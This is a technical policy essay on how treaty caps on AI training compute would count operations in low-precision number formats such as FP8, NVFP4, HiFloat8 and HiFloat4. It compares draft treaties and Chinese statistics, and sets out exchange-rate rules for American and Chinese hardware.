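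A more basic problem is that the coefficient describes inference, as they acknowledge in a footnote. In training, only the forward product combines two-valued parameters with short activations. The product that carries the error back combines the parameters with gradients. If the gradients are 16-bit numbers and the chip only needs to add them, this product saves the multiplication energy but not the addition energy. The product that yields the parameter corrections saves nothing. With the same energy figures, the three products come to 0.05 + 0.64 + 2 = 2.7 operations per parameter and token. That would raise the effective cap by a factor of 2.2 instead of 38. Even this figure assumes a purpose-built chip, and it doesn't account for how much a two-valued network learns from each token.

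### The 2023 draft and its 32-bit unit

Two draft treaties define the operation they count, but neither contains an annex of exchange rates between formats. The earlier one, from the AI company Conjecture, is *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). It proposes banning AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP and regulating those above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP. It defines FLOP as "single-precision (32-bit) floating point operations". The definition contains no rule for any other format, so an FP8 operation could count in at least three ways.

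| Reading of the definition | Weight of an FP8 operation | Largest all-FP8 run under the 10^24 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Only 32-bit operations count | 0 | No limit |
| 32 bits is just the customary description of an operation | 1 | 10^24 |
| Other formats convert by bit length | 1/4 | 4 × 10^24 |

The literal reading would defeat the treaty, because developers were already training large models in 16 bits in 2023, and a cap on 32-bit operations alone would have missed nearly all of their arithmetic. The count for an FP8 run would depend on the longer format in which FP8 training adds up the products. If that format is FP32, the addition in each multiply-accumulate is a single-precision operation, so half of the run's operations count. If it is slightly shorter than FP32, as Patel reports for NVIDIA's chips, none of them count.

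A court or review conference would probably reject a reading that makes the cap meaningless. As a backstop, the draft also bans human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of compute. But the draft's purpose doesn't determine whether the rate should be 1 or 1/4. An equal-loss conversion would give a fourth answer, about 0.91 to 0.94, because an FP32 operation is worth slightly more than a BF16 one.

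### "Whichever is higher"

MIRI's draft treaty uses 16 bits as the reference and adds a safeguard. Under the definition by Scher and colleagues, FLOP "shall be counted as either the equivalent operations to" FP16 or the total operations in the format used, "whichever is higher". In symbols,

count = max(Σ (e_f × N_f), Σ N_f)

where e_f is the number of FP16 operations to which one operation in format f is equivalent.

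Every basis above gives short formats an e_f of 1 or less, so the total for a run in those formats is at least as high as the equivalent. The draft therefore in effect uses an unweighted count for low-precision training, with each FP8 or FP4 operation counted as one. It also describes FLOP as a number of "mathematical operations", which should cover INT8.

The equivalent does matter for FP32, where it is higher than the total, but the draft doesn't define "equivalent". If it follows bit length, each FP32 operation counts as two, and the cap allows only 5 × 10^23 of them. Scaling up the energy figures for FP16 gives 3.4 instead of two, and an equal-loss comparison gives about 1.06. Little money is at stake, because few developers would train a large model mainly in FP32. Still, a treaty shouldn't leave inspectors to choose between rates that differ by a factor of three.

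The definition also doesn't specify whether to compare the counts for the whole run or for each format separately. Suppose a run uses 10^24 operations, 10% in FP32 and 90% in FP8, and inspectors convert by bit length. The FP16 equivalent of the whole run is 0.65 × 10^24, so the higher number is the unconverted total, 10^24. If inspectors compare each format separately, the FP32 operations count double and the FP8 operations count once, for a total of 1.1 × 10^24. The run would then violate the treaty, although it complies when compared as a whole.

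The vague word "equivalent" would be useful if it meant the number of FP16 operations that an ordinary chip would need for the same matrix products. The clause would then close the gaps that ternary networks, table lookups and packed multiplications leave in a count of executed operations. Each FP32 operation would count as one FP16 operation, which is close to its measured worth. One sentence in the definition would be enough to establish this meaning.

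### Clusters in TPP, runs in operations

The same draft measures chips on a different scale. It allows groups of chips to stay outside monitored facilities if their combined capacity is no more than 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues give that limit as both 15,840 trillion operations per second and 253,440 TPP, which are equivalent only for 16-bit operations. The draft adds up the chips' TPP, so a cluster at the limit may perform four times as many operations per second in FP4 as in FP16. In a training run's total, however, an FP4 operation counts as much as an FP16 one.

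| Format | Trillion operations per second at 253,440 TPP | Days to 10^24 operations at full speed | Days at 50% of full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 15,840 | 730 | 1,461 |
| FP8 | 31,680 | 365 | 730 |
| FP4 | 63,360 | 183 | 365 |

MIRI cites the 730 days as a reason to think the limits fit together, since a run that long would be unprecedented and someone might notice it. The commentary in the draft treaty also gets two years, but it assumes FP8 at 50% of full speed. Neither calculation covers FP4. H100s have no 4-bit circuits, but Blackwell chips do. Six of them, with a combined TPP of 240,000, would stay under the cluster limit and reach 10^24 FP4 operations in about 193 days at full speed.

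The 183-day figure overstates the danger, however. A developer hiding a cluster from inspectors cares only about how well the model trains, not how the treaty counts the operations. Matching 10^24 BF16 operations would take roughly 385 to 430 days at full speed with 84% of the arithmetic in NVFP4 and the rest in BF16, compared with about 385 to 405 days with FP8. Using 4 bits therefore gives the developer little or no advantage over 8 bits today, and MIRI's assumption of FP8 is reasonable. That could change if developers learned to run every layer in 4 bits.

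The mismatch is still worth fixing, because better 4-bit training would shorten the time without any change in the cluster limit. Drafters could limit a cluster's operations per second in its fastest format, but two Blackwell chips would then exceed the limit. A less drastic option is to halve the limit to 8 H100-equivalents, which Scher and colleagues mention as a possible revision for other reasons. An all-FP4 run would then take at least a year.

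### Official conversions in China

Governments have some experience with reference formats, though mostly for counting hardware. China specifies the number format when it publishes its national AI computing capacity. Gao (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* ("Report: China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second in the world"), cites a National Data Administration figure of 1.59 million petaFLOP/s "(FP16)", or 1,590 exaFLOP/s, at the end of 2025. By the end of June 2026 the capacity had reached 2,185 exaFLOP/s, also in FP16, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2026). That is equivalent to about 2.2 million H100s.

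Earlier Chinese statistics used FP32. One set gave the world's AI computing capacity in 2021 as 232 exaFLOP/s "converted to FP32", and added it to the capacity of ordinary servers and supercomputers. Beijing's definitions for data centres also express capacity in FP32. If the conversion followed bit length, the same AI chips would have counted as 464 exaFLOP/s in FP16, so a country's reported capacity could double just from a change of unit.

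The scope of the figures also varies. CAICT, a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), calculated a national total of 135 exaFLOP/s in its *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index*. That total excludes Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, and for general-purpose computing it counts only servers. Comparing it with the 2026 figure would mix different kinds of machines and possibly different formats. The appendix to MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* sets targets for 2023 to 2025, which also require a stable unit.

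These statistics show that Chinese officials are used to stating a reference format, and their current choice of FP16 matches MIRI's. But the statistics don't include a rate for converting training operations between formats. If a chip supports FP16, a statistician can look up its rated speed in that format and ignore the others. A finished FP8 training run has no FP16 total to look up, so someone has to decide how many FP16 operations each FP8 operation counts as.

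### Objections to fixed rates

Equal-loss exchange rates depend on the model. *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* measures the loss gap to BF16 for three models, each trained with two 4-bit layouts. Converting these gaps with the same conversion factor as before gives these values for the average operation in each run.

| Model | Gap with E2M1 | Worth | Gap with E1M2 | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
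| 1.5 billion parameters, dense | 1.26% | 0.68 | 0.97% | 0.74 |
| 7.9 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.36% | 0.48 | 1.85% | 0.57 |
| 124 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 1.73% | 0.59 | 1.39% | 0.65 |

An operation's worth doesn't rise or fall steadily with model size, so a simple correction for parameter count wouldn't help. The amount of compute assigned to each percentage point comes from a different model, so the true values could vary more or less than these. But if the annex treated the average operation in all six runs as worth 0.6, the error would be at most about 25% in either direction, which is within the 30% that the European Commission tolerates. Under a ban, though, a developer who knew that its model did better than the listed rate could get somewhat more training than the cap was meant to allow.

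The training recipe matters as much as the model, and an annex could account for that. Under MIRI's draft, runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only approved methods from an "AI Technique Whitelist". The treaty's technical body could set a rate for each approved low-precision training recipe, so that an NVFP4 operation in a good recipe counted for more than one in a poor recipe. Inspectors would then have to check the recipe as well as the format, but they would already see the training code because the draft requires developers to submit it before such a run.

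Measuring a rate properly takes a long experiment, because the ranking of methods settles late. Agrusa and colleagues attribute the early changes in ranking to noise, to the random signs used in the Hadamard rotation, and to methods that converge at different speeds. They consider short runs useful only for detecting catastrophic failures. A test like theirs, with 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, takes 4.8 × 10^22 operations. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 operations costs around a million dollars, which puts the test at about $50,000, or $100,000 with a BF16 run for comparison. An international body could afford that, but it would also need to keep complete records. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), the detailed loss history of one 4-bit recipe is missing after step 19,000. The researchers recovered 74 later values from logs, but only 18 observations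 fell on the same step as a BF16 measurement.

Research also makes the rates outdated. An NVFP4 operation was worth about 0.56 under NVIDIA's 2025 method and 0.64 under the one that Agrusa and colleagues tested in 2026. If the annex had kept the old rate, a 4-bit run at the cap would have received 11% more training than intended. That error is small compared with the threefold yearly progress in algorithms, and revising the rates every year would limit it. Miotti already provides for a conference at least once a year to review the thresholds.

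Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body may change the FLOP thresholds immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days. This power doesn't cover the definition of FLOP, so it can't be used to correct an exchange rate. Lowering the threshold would offset a rate that had become too generous, but it would also tighten the limit for developers who train in BF16 and gained nothing from the error.

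Bargaining over the rates is harder to deal with than error. Cutting the NVFP4 rate from 0.6 to 0.5 would let a 4-bit developer perform 14% more operations, so countries whose companies train in that format have a reason to push for it. An unweighted count has no rates to bargain over. Scheduled revision doesn't solve the problem, because the United States and China would each have a veto under MIRI's draft, and a country that benefited from an outdated rate could refuse to change it.

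The parties could let discounts expire, so that a veto would make the cap stricter. Each rate below 1 would last a year and return to 1 unless every council member renewed it. Operations in formats missing from the annex would also count at a rate of 1, which would give developers a reason to submit evidence for a new format before using it. They would have as much reason to submit poor evidence, because testing a format with a weak training method makes it look nearly worthless and could lead to a lower rate. The technical body should therefore run its own tests with the best method it knows.

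The loss gaps above give exchange rates of 0.77 at most, so a cautious body could also round up to 0.8 for every block-scaled 4-bit format and set 1 for FP8. The usual 4-bit run could then perform 1.2 × 10^24 operations under a cap of 10^24, a gain equal to about two months of algorithmic progress. That is a small benefit for a system that needs an annex, a testing programme and a yearly negotiation.

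A rate of 0.8 still isn't safe, because developers can choose when to use the discounted operations. NVIDIA's 4-bit run caught up with FP8 when the company switched to BF16 for the last 18% of training. About 69% of the operations in such a run are in NVFP4, and the model trains about as well as it would in FP8. At a rate of 0.8, the developer could perform 1.16 × 10^24 operations and lose almost no quality. Only a rate of 1, or very close to it, would prevent this, and at 1 the entry in the annex has no effect.

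## Chinese number formats under the three rules

An annex of exchange rates would have to cover formats that only one party's chips run in hardware. The Chinese company Huawei has designed two such formats for its Ascend AI chips, the 8-bit HiFloat8 and the 4-bit HiFloat4. HiFloat8 has the same number of bits as FP8, and HiFloat4 the same number as NVFP4, so only an exchange rate could count them differently from those formats.

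### HiFloat8 bit by bit

Standard FP8 has one layout for range and another for precision. HiFloat8 instead varies the split between exponent and mantissa bits from number to number, so numbers near 1 get more mantissa bits than very large or very small ones. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) divide the eight bits into four fields in *Ascend HiFloat8 Format for Deep Learning*.

- The sign takes one bit.
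- The "dot" field takes two to four bits. It holds a code for the length of the exponent.
- The exponent takes zero to four bits. The first gives its sign and the others its size, without the leading 1, which the chip puts back.
- The mantissa takes the remaining one to three bits.

The dot codes differ in length, but none of them is the beginning of another, so the chip always knows where the code ends.

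| Dot code | Exponent bits | Exponents | Mantissa bits | Positive numbers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0001 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 to 1.875 |
| 001 | 1 | ±1 | 3 | 0.5 to 0.94 and 2 to 3.75 |
| 01 | 2 | ±2, ±3 | 3 | 0.125 to 0.47 and 4 to 15 |
| 10 | 3 | ±4 to ±7 | 2 | 0.008 to 0.11 and 16 to 224 |
| 11 | 4 | ±8 to ±15 | 1 | 0.00003 to 0.006 and 256 to 32,768 |
| 0000 | none | −22 to −16 | none | seven powers of two, from 2^−22 to 2^−16 |

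In the pattern 01100101, the sign bit is 0, so the number is positive. The dot code, 11, means that the next four bits, 0010, are the exponent. The first of these makes the exponent positive, and putting the omitted leading 1 back in front of the other three gives 1010, or ten. The last bit is the mantissa, and 1.1 in binary is 1.5. The number is 1.5 × 2^10 = 1,536, and the nearest values the format can represent are 1,024 and 2,048.

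The code 01010111 represents a small number. Its dot code is 10, so the next three bits, 101, are the exponent. The first of these makes the exponent negative, and the other two, with an implied leading 1, become 101, or five. The mantissa bits are 11, which gives 1.75. The value is therefore 1.75 × 2^−5, or about 0.055, and the nearest values the format can represent are 0.047 and 0.0625.

| | HiFloat8 | FP8 (E4M3) | FP8 (E5M2) |
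|---|---|---|---|
| Largest value | 32,768 | 448 | 57,344 |
| Smallest positive value | 2^−22 | 2^−9 | 2^−16 |
| Powers of two covered | 38 | 18 | 32 |
| Mantissa bits near 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Mantissa bits near 100 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Mantissa bits near 1,000 | 1 | out of range | 2 |

HiFloat8 thus matches E4M3 between 0.125 and 15 and covers a wider range than E5M2, almost as wide as FP16's. Its rounding is coarse at the extremes, where the error can reach 20% with one mantissa bit, compared with at most about 6% with three.

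How much this reduces accuracy depends on where a model's numbers lie. In *Unleashing Low-Bit Inference on Ascend NPUs*, a Huawei study of finished models, Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026) found that most parameters of the language model Qwen3-8B lie between 2^−9 and 2^−5, where HiFloat8 has only one or two mantissa bits. Without scale factors, HiFloat8 stored them about as accurately as E5M2 and less accurately than E4M3. With a separate scale factor for each channel (one row or column of the table), it did about as well as MXFP8, the 8-bit Microscaling format. An annex entry for HiFloat8 would therefore have to state the scaling method too.

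### How well HiFloat8 trains

Luo and colleagues tested HiFloat8 before any chip could run it. They rounded the inputs of each matrix product to values HiFloat8 can hold, then multiplied them in a longer format on Huawei and NVIDIA chips. Half of their language-model runs used only loss scaling, which multiplies the model's error by a large number before the backward pass so that small gradients don't underflow. The other half also used a power-of-two scale factor for each table of numbers, updated every ten steps.

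The paper compares perplexities with those of ordinary FP16 runs. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which gives the last column.

| Model | Tokens (billions) | Perplexity, FP16 | Perplexity, HiFloat8 | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 3.3 | 7.40 | 7.53 | +0.87% |
| GPT-3 design, 350 million | 14.8 | 17.43 | 17.52 | +0.18% |
| GPT-3 design, 2.7 billion | 10.5 | 14.96 | 15.04 | +0.20% |
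| GPT-3 design, 6.7 billion | 21.3 | 13.06 | 13.14 | +0.24% |
| The same, with table scaling | 21.3 | 13.06 | 12.99 | −0.21% |
| GPT-3 design, 13 billion, with table scaling | 14.8 | 12.62 | 12.54 | −0.25% |
| LLaMA, 7 billion, with table scaling | 14.8 | 8.25 | 8.28 | +0.17% |
| LLaMA, 13 billion, with table scaling | 8.9 | 8.71 | 8.74 | +0.16% |

Every gap except T5's is within a quarter of a percent of zero. At the earlier figure of 36% more tokens per percentage point, the average operation in those HiFloat8 runs would be worth between 0.93 and 1.08 FP16 operations. For T5, which had the fewest tokens, the value is 0.77. Values above 1 are implausible for a format that discards information and probably reflect noise, since the paired runs started from different random parameters.

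These runs were short. The largest took about 1.2 × 10^21 operations, roughly a thousandth of MIRI's proposed cap, and the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model was trained on little more than one token per parameter. If the penalty for rounding grows with training length, as the Tencent formula predicts, these runs would be too short to show most of it.

The closest thing to a replication outside Huawei is *Max-Window Scale Estimation for Near-Lossless HiF8 W8A8 Quantization-Aware Training* (2026), by Cheng, Shi and colleagues, who list no Huawei affiliation. Using eight 80-gigabyte GPUs, they trained a finished 1-billion-parameter model, OpenPangu-Embedded-1B, for another 10,000 steps, or about 10 billion tokens, rather than training a model from scratch. HiFloat8 covered about 60% of the parameters, and the first 500 steps ran entirely in BF16. The loss differed from that of a matching BF16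 run by 0.11% on average.

Cheng and colleagues warn that a model can be damaged without its loss showing it. In one earlier run, the final loss was only 0.24% above BF16, but the score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 42.5% to 41.3%. They attribute the drop to scale factors that lagged behind the data, so that the largest activations hit the format's limit. Their other runs at the same learning rate also scored below the baseline on this test. But they compared all of these runs with essentially the same BF16 baseline, and a baseline that scored high by chance would produce the same pattern. The evidence is too weak to justify abandoning equal loss as a basis for rates, but it is a reason to check test scores as well.

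No outside group appears to have published a HiFloat8 training run from scratch. Neither of these teams trained the same model in standard FP8, so their results cannot be used to rank the two formats, but they support a worth near 1 for both.

### HiFloat4 and training on Ascend chips

HiFloat4 is a block-scaled format with three layers of scale factors. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Inference* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a group as 64 four-bit numbers that share 32 bits of scale factors.

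- One 8-bit factor applies to all 64 numbers. It has six exponent bits and two mantissa bits.
- Eight single bits each cover eight numbers and double them if the bit is 1.
- Sixteen single bits each cover four numbers and double them again.

The 4-bit numbers run from −1.75 to 1.75 in steps of 0.25. Suppose the group's factor is 2^−5, or 0.03125, and a stored number is 1.25. If both of the bits that cover it are 1, its value is 0.03125 × 4 × 1.25 = 0.156. If both are 0, its value is 0.039. The extra bits allow bigger steps for a cluster of large numbers while keeping the steps small for the rest of the group.

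In total, a group takes 64 × 4 + 32 = 288 bits, or 4.5 bits per value, the same as NVFP4. Luo and colleagues tested the formats on random numbers from a bell curve and found that the mean squared rounding error of NVFP4 was 1.32 times that of HiFloat4, and the error of MXFP4 was 1.89 times that of HiFloat4.

The main training evidence is again from Huawei. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* trained three models from scratch on 50 billion tokens each, with every linear layer except the output layer in emulated 4-bit arithmetic. The table gives the loss gap to BF16. The figure after the arrow is what one 4-bit operation is worth, using the same conversion as before and correcting for the share of arithmetic that stayed in longer formats.

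| Model | Share in 4 bits | HiFloat4 | NVFP4 | MXFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPangu, 1 billion parameters | 80% | 1.25% → 0.60 | 1.26% → 0.60 | 1.75% → 0.48 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 77% | 0.85% → 0.70 | 0.99% → 0.66 | 1.44% → 0.53 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion, mixture of experts | 96% | 0.88% → 0.75 | 0.99% → 0.73 | 1.55% → 0.60 |

HiFloat4 is ahead of NVFP4 by at most 0.14 percentage points of loss, and the researchers concede they can't separate such margins from run-to-run variation. Only the OpenPangu result averages several runs. The researchers expect a longer run would widen the gaps to BF16.

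The formats differ more in the stabilising techniques they need. On the OpenPangu model, HiFloat4 reached a gap of 1.55% with no such techniques, whereas NVFP4 diverged unless the software first scaled each whole table. Stochastic rounding helped MXFP4 slightly but added more than four percentage points to HiFloat4's gap.

The Huawei study also tested NVFP4 under harsher conditions than NVIDIA's own recipe sets. NVIDIA leaves about 15% of the linear layers in BF16 and scales parameters in two-dimensional blocks. The study omitted both steps for NVFP4 and HiFloat4, so it formally treated the formats equally, but Huawei was still testing a rival's format without the rival's full method. No one outside Huawei seems to have replicated the HiFloat4 results.

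Another recent Ascend project is *BitCPM4-CANN-8B*, one of a family of ternary models with up to 8 billion parameters trained on the Ascend 910B. The developers call this "1.58-bit" training, but the ternary parameters did not make it faster: each chip sustained 148 trillion operations per second, compared with 155 trillion in ordinary training. This suggests that the chips still multiplied in 16 bits. If so, every rule would count the run as 16-bit training.

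### The scale format that DeepSeek named

On 21 August 2025 DeepSeek released its V3.1 model and wrote that the model used a "UE8M0 FP8 Scale". In a comment under the announcement, the company added that the format was meant for the next generation of Chinese chips, according to Geopolitechs' *A Single Sentence From DeepSeek Sends Chinese Chip Stocks Soaring*. Jiang's *DeepSeek’s ‘UE8M0 FP8’ innovation seen as boost for China’s AI self-sufficiency* notes that DeepSeek did not name a chip maker.

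UE8M0 is a format for scale factors. The name stands for unsigned, eight exponent bits and no mantissa bits, so the format can hold only powers of two, from 2^−127 to 2^127. The chip still multiplies ordinary FP8 numbers. The Microscaling formats use the same kind of scale factor, so UE8M0 is not particularly Chinese.

Powers of two make the hardware simpler, because applying the factor only means adding to an exponent. They fit the data less exactly, but in FP8 the loss of accuracy is small. The group in the MXFP4 example has 3.3 as its largest number and 1.2 as another. In E4M3 the ideal factor would be 3.3 ÷ 448 = 0.0074, which UE8M0 rounds up to 2^−7, or 0.0078. The chip then stores 3.25 and 1.25, with errors of 1.5% and 4%, compared with 9% and 17% in MXFP4.

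Engineers disagree about whether the loss of precision matters. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) calls power-of-two factors the most common and safest choice in industry, but warns that their rounding noise can build up in the backward pass. LMSYS itself used FP32 factors, which kept the training loss closer to that of BF16. *Elucidating the Design Space of FP4 training* (2025) found that power-of-two factors did better than E4M3 factors in small 4-bit models, because E4M3 lacks range. The two findings are compatible, since an FP32 factor has both range and precision.

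### Which chips run which formats

Huawei's Ascend 910C has no hardware for any of these short floating-point formats. The Ascend 950 series adds FP8, MXFP8, HiFloat8 and MXFP4, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. Huawei's programming reference for *asc_enable_hif8*, the command that switches on HiFloat8 multiplication, also lists the 950PR and 950DT as supported and earlier generations as unsupported.

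| Chip | Status | Short floating-point formats in hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | Shipped | None |
| Ascend 950PR | Launched in 2026 | FP8, MXFP8, HiFloat8, MXFP4 |
| Ascend 950DT | On product pages; planned for late 2026 | FP8, MXFP8, HiFloat8, MXFP4 |
| Ascend 960 | Planned for late 2027 | The same, plus HiFloat4 |
| Ascend 970 | Planned for late 2028 | 8-bit and 4-bit formats |
| Moore Threads GPUs (MUSA 3.1) | Available, on weak evidence | FP8 |

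The planned dates come from Huawei's roadmap, as reported by Converge Digest. The 950PR is already on the market in the Atlas 350 card, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026), but Huawei designed that chip mainly for running finished models. The 950DT is the chip meant for training. Huawei already lists a server with eight of them, but that doesn't prove that customers have received any.

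The HiFloat4 pretraining study says that no Ascend chip runs MXFP4 natively yet, but Huawei's product pages list an MXFP4 speed for the 950 series. The researchers used older 910B3 chips and may have had only those in mind. The evidence is clearer for HiFloat4, because the study says that no chip for it exists and Huawei leaves it out of the formats for its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a large cluster built from 950DT chips.

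Peak speeds have also changed between Huawei's roadmap and its products. In September 2025 Huawei promised 2 petaFLOP/s in MXFP4 for the 950 series, and Epoch AI uses that figure for the 950PR in its assessment of the company. The Atlas 350 delivers 1.56 petaFLOP/s. The 950DT also delivers 1.56 per chip in the eight-chip server, but 1.78 in the SuperPoD.

Information on other makers is poorer. BestHub's *What Is UE8M0 FP8 and Why It’s Boosting China’s Next‑Gen AI Chips*, a developer article that cites little evidence, says many Chinese chips still rely on 16-bit formats and INT8 and that Moore Threads advertises native FP8. A reliable list of the formats supported by chips from Cambricon, another Chinese designer, is hard to find.

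### What each rule makes of them

Under an unweighted count, an operation in HiFloat8 or HiFloat4 counts as one if the legal definition covers it. The AI Act describes a floating-point number as typically an integer of fixed precision scaled by an exponent. HiFloat8's precision varies, so a developer might argue that its operations fall outside the definition.

The argument is weak. Every HiFloat8 number is also a 4-bit integer times a power of two, so four bits of fixed precision are enough to write them all. For example, 1,536 is 12 × 2^7, and 0.055 (rounded) is 14 × 2^−8. Standard formats such as FP32 also lose significant digits near zero, and they are still considered floating-point. The word "typically" also leaves room for unusual encodings.

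HiFloat4 is more exposed because a developer could plausibly call its operations integer operations. Its 4-bit numbers are evenly spaced, like integers, and Luo and colleagues designed the group so that a chip can multiply and add all 64 pairs in integer arithmetic and apply the main scale factors at the end. (The HiFloat8 code is similarly ambiguous. The example in Huawei's reference declares the inputs as 8-bit integers, and the mode switch tells the chip to read them as HiFloat8.) The American phrase "integer or floating-point operations" covers both readings.

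Bit-length weighting gives HiFloat8 a weight of 8/16, no matter how its eight bits are split between exponent and mantissa. UE8M0 changes the weight of an FP8 operation only if the rule counts scale bits, and then only slightly. When 32 numbers share a scale factor, as in MXFP8, each number takes 8.25 bits and the weight rises from 0.50 to 0.516. HiFloat8 with one scale factor for a whole table would stay at 0.50.

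HiFloat4 has three candidate lengths. The chip applies the sixteen finest scale bits to the 4-bit numbers, which turns them into 5-bit integers, and then multiplies those integers. The example circuit for NVFP4 also multiplies 5-bit integers.

| Length that the rule uses | Weight of a HiFloat4 operation | Operations allowed under a cap of 10^24, all in HiFloat4 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored number, 4 bits | 0.250 | 4.0 × 10^24 |
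| With its share of the scale, 4.5 bits | 0.281 | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| Number that enters the multiplier, 5 bits | 0.313 | 3.2 × 10^24 |

TPP refers to the inputs of the operation, which could mean the first length or the last. A treaty that copied this wording should specify which length it means. Any of these choices treats HiFloat4 and NVFP4 alike.

However, a minimum group size of 16, the earlier safeguard against shrinking groups, would treat NVFP4 and HiFloat4 differently. NVFP4 would pass, but on a strict reading HiFloat4 would fail, because its finest scale bits cover only four numbers, even though its main scale factor covers 64. Both formats use half a bit per value for scale, so a limit on scale bits per value would treat them equally and still guard against shrinking groups.

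The exchange rate for each format depends on whether the parties base it on speed, energy or equal loss. The eight-chip 950DT server does 3.40 petaFLOP/s in BF16, 6.43 in HiFloat8 and 12.48 in MXFP4. If the parties used these speeds, a HiFloat8 operation would count as 0.53 of a BF16 operation and an MXFP4 operation as 0.27. On an energy basis, an NVFP4 operation would count for more than a HiFloat4 operation, because Luo and colleagues estimate that HiFloat4 circuits use about 10% less power to compute the same products. On an equal-loss basis, the evidence supports counting a HiFloat8 operation as one BF16 operation and giving HiFloat4 the same rate as NVFP4.

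### Setting a rate for a format that one state uses

Each state would bargain for low rates for its own formats. Suppose China obtained a rate of 0.9 for HiFloat8 while FP8 stayed at 1. A developer with 95% of its arithmetic in HiFloat8 could then perform about 10% more operations than an FP8 developer, a gain worth roughly a month of algorithmic progress. That gain is small, but neither government would like to concede it based only on the other's claims.

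A joint test would fix a model, a body of text and a number of tokens, and compare each format with the same BF16 baseline. The ICME 2026 Grand Challenge, a research competition, is a small precedent. It named HiFloat8 as the target format and allowed an accuracy loss below 0.5%, according to *Boundary-Protection W8A8 HiFloat8 Quantization for Large-Scale Text-to-Video Diffusion Transformers* (2026). The entry described in that paper converted a finished video model. The run by Cheng and colleagues appears to come from the same competition. A treaty body's test would need training from scratch and far more tokens, but it could also fix the task in advance and leave the method open.

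Leaving the method open matters here because a test that imposed stochastic rounding on every format would make HiFloat4 look nearly worthless, and one that forbade whole-table scaling would make NVFP4 training diverge. The rate should therefore follow the best result that either side can demonstrate. China would then gain nothing from submitting a weak HiFloat4 run, because American researchers could submit a stronger one.

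They wouldn't need Ascend chips for this. BF16 can represent every HiFloat8 and HiFloat4 value exactly, and an NVIDIA chip that multiplies two of these values in BF16 and keeps the result in FP32 gets the exact product. Only sums of many products could differ slightly between machines. *BAPS* (2026) emulates HiFloat8 in a similar way, using FP16 for the calculations, and Huawei has published source code for the number type in *hif8_t* (2025).

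Both sides would first have to agree on what the format does in awkward cases, such as numbers too large for it to represent. Even standard formats don't fully settle these cases. *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of formats with test values, shows that implementations of E4M3 differ in how they handle 1,000, which is too large for that format. Some store 448 and others store an error code, and the Microscaling standard permits both. HiFloat8 stores 1,000 as 1,024, but it also has optional behaviours for even larger numbers.

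Such questions are easy to settle for HiFloat8. It has only 256 bit patterns and BF16 has only 65,536, so a laboratory can check every conversion from BF16. Even with Huawei's version of stochastic rounding, the same input always gives the same output, because the circuit takes its "random" threshold from the last bits of the number it is rounding.

The United States could argue that nearly all the evidence on these formats comes from Huawei, which sells the chips, and that no discount should apply until others have repeated the experiments. It could add that Huawei advertises HiFloat8 as close to FP16 in precision, which is hard to reconcile with a request for a rate well below 1.

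China's best case is for equal treatment. HiFloat8 has performed about as well as expected of FP8, and HiFloat4 matches NVFP4 within the noise, so a separate and stricter rate for either would be arbitrary. *Exploring HiFloat8* (Zhao and Zhang, 2026), a Huawei conference talk, goes further and presents the format as a remedy for the overflows and complex scaling of standard FP8. That claim might persuade engineers, but a negotiator should be careful with it, because a format that trains better deserves a higher rate. China could also object to any early discount for 4-bit formats, because NVIDIA already sells chips that run NVFP4, while Huawei doesn't plan to ship HiFloat4 in hardware before late 2027.

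If the parties can't agree on a test, they need a default weight, and it should be 1, as for any other format missing from the annex. A default based on bit length would be simpler, but it would give an untested HiFloat8 operation a weight of 0.5 when the evidence suggests about 1, so the state that uses the format would have a strong reason to block the test. With a default of 1, users of HiFloat8 would lose almost nothing, and a state that wants a discount for HiFloat4 would have to show that it is justified.

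## One cap applied to American and Chinese hardware

Suppose a treaty caps every training run at 10^26 operations, and three developers train under it. The 4-bit developer is American, uses NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra chips, and does 90% of its arithmetic in FP4 and 10% in BF16. The 16-bit developer is Chinese and trains wholly in BF16, because its chips have no faster floating-point format. The 8-bit developer, which could be in either country, does 90% of its arithmetic in FP8 and 10% in BF16.

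A developer's country doesn't fully determine which chips or number formats it can use. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) cites the research firm TrendForce's projection that foreign suppliers will have 21% of China's AI server market in 2026, down from 34% in 2025. The United States has licensed some sales of NVIDIA's H200, as VOA notes, and that chip can train in FP8. A Chinese developer whose chips have fast INT8 circuits could also try INT8 training.

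A 90% share for FP4 is generous too. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the white paper for a family of NVIDIA models, describes keeping the last 15% of the network in higher precision, along with the attention projections and some other sensitive layers. In one type of layer, FP4 rounded as many as 40% of the values to zero.

### What each developer may train

If one FP4 operation is worth r BF16 operations, the average operation in the 4-bit developer's run is worth 0.9r + 0.1 BF16 operations. For illustration, if r = 0.8, the average is 0.82, and the three rules give the following results.

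- **Unweighted count.** The developer may do 10^26 operations, worth 0.82 × 10^26 BF16 operations.
- **Bit-length weighting.** The average operation counts as (0.9 × 0.25) + 0.1 = 0.325. The developer may do 10^26 ÷ 0.325 = 3.08 × 10^26 operations, worth 3.08 × 0.82 = 2.52 × 10^26.
- **Equal-loss rate.** The average operation counts as what it is worth, 0.82. The developer may do 10^26 ÷ 0.82 = 1.22 × 10^26 operations, worth exactly 10^26.

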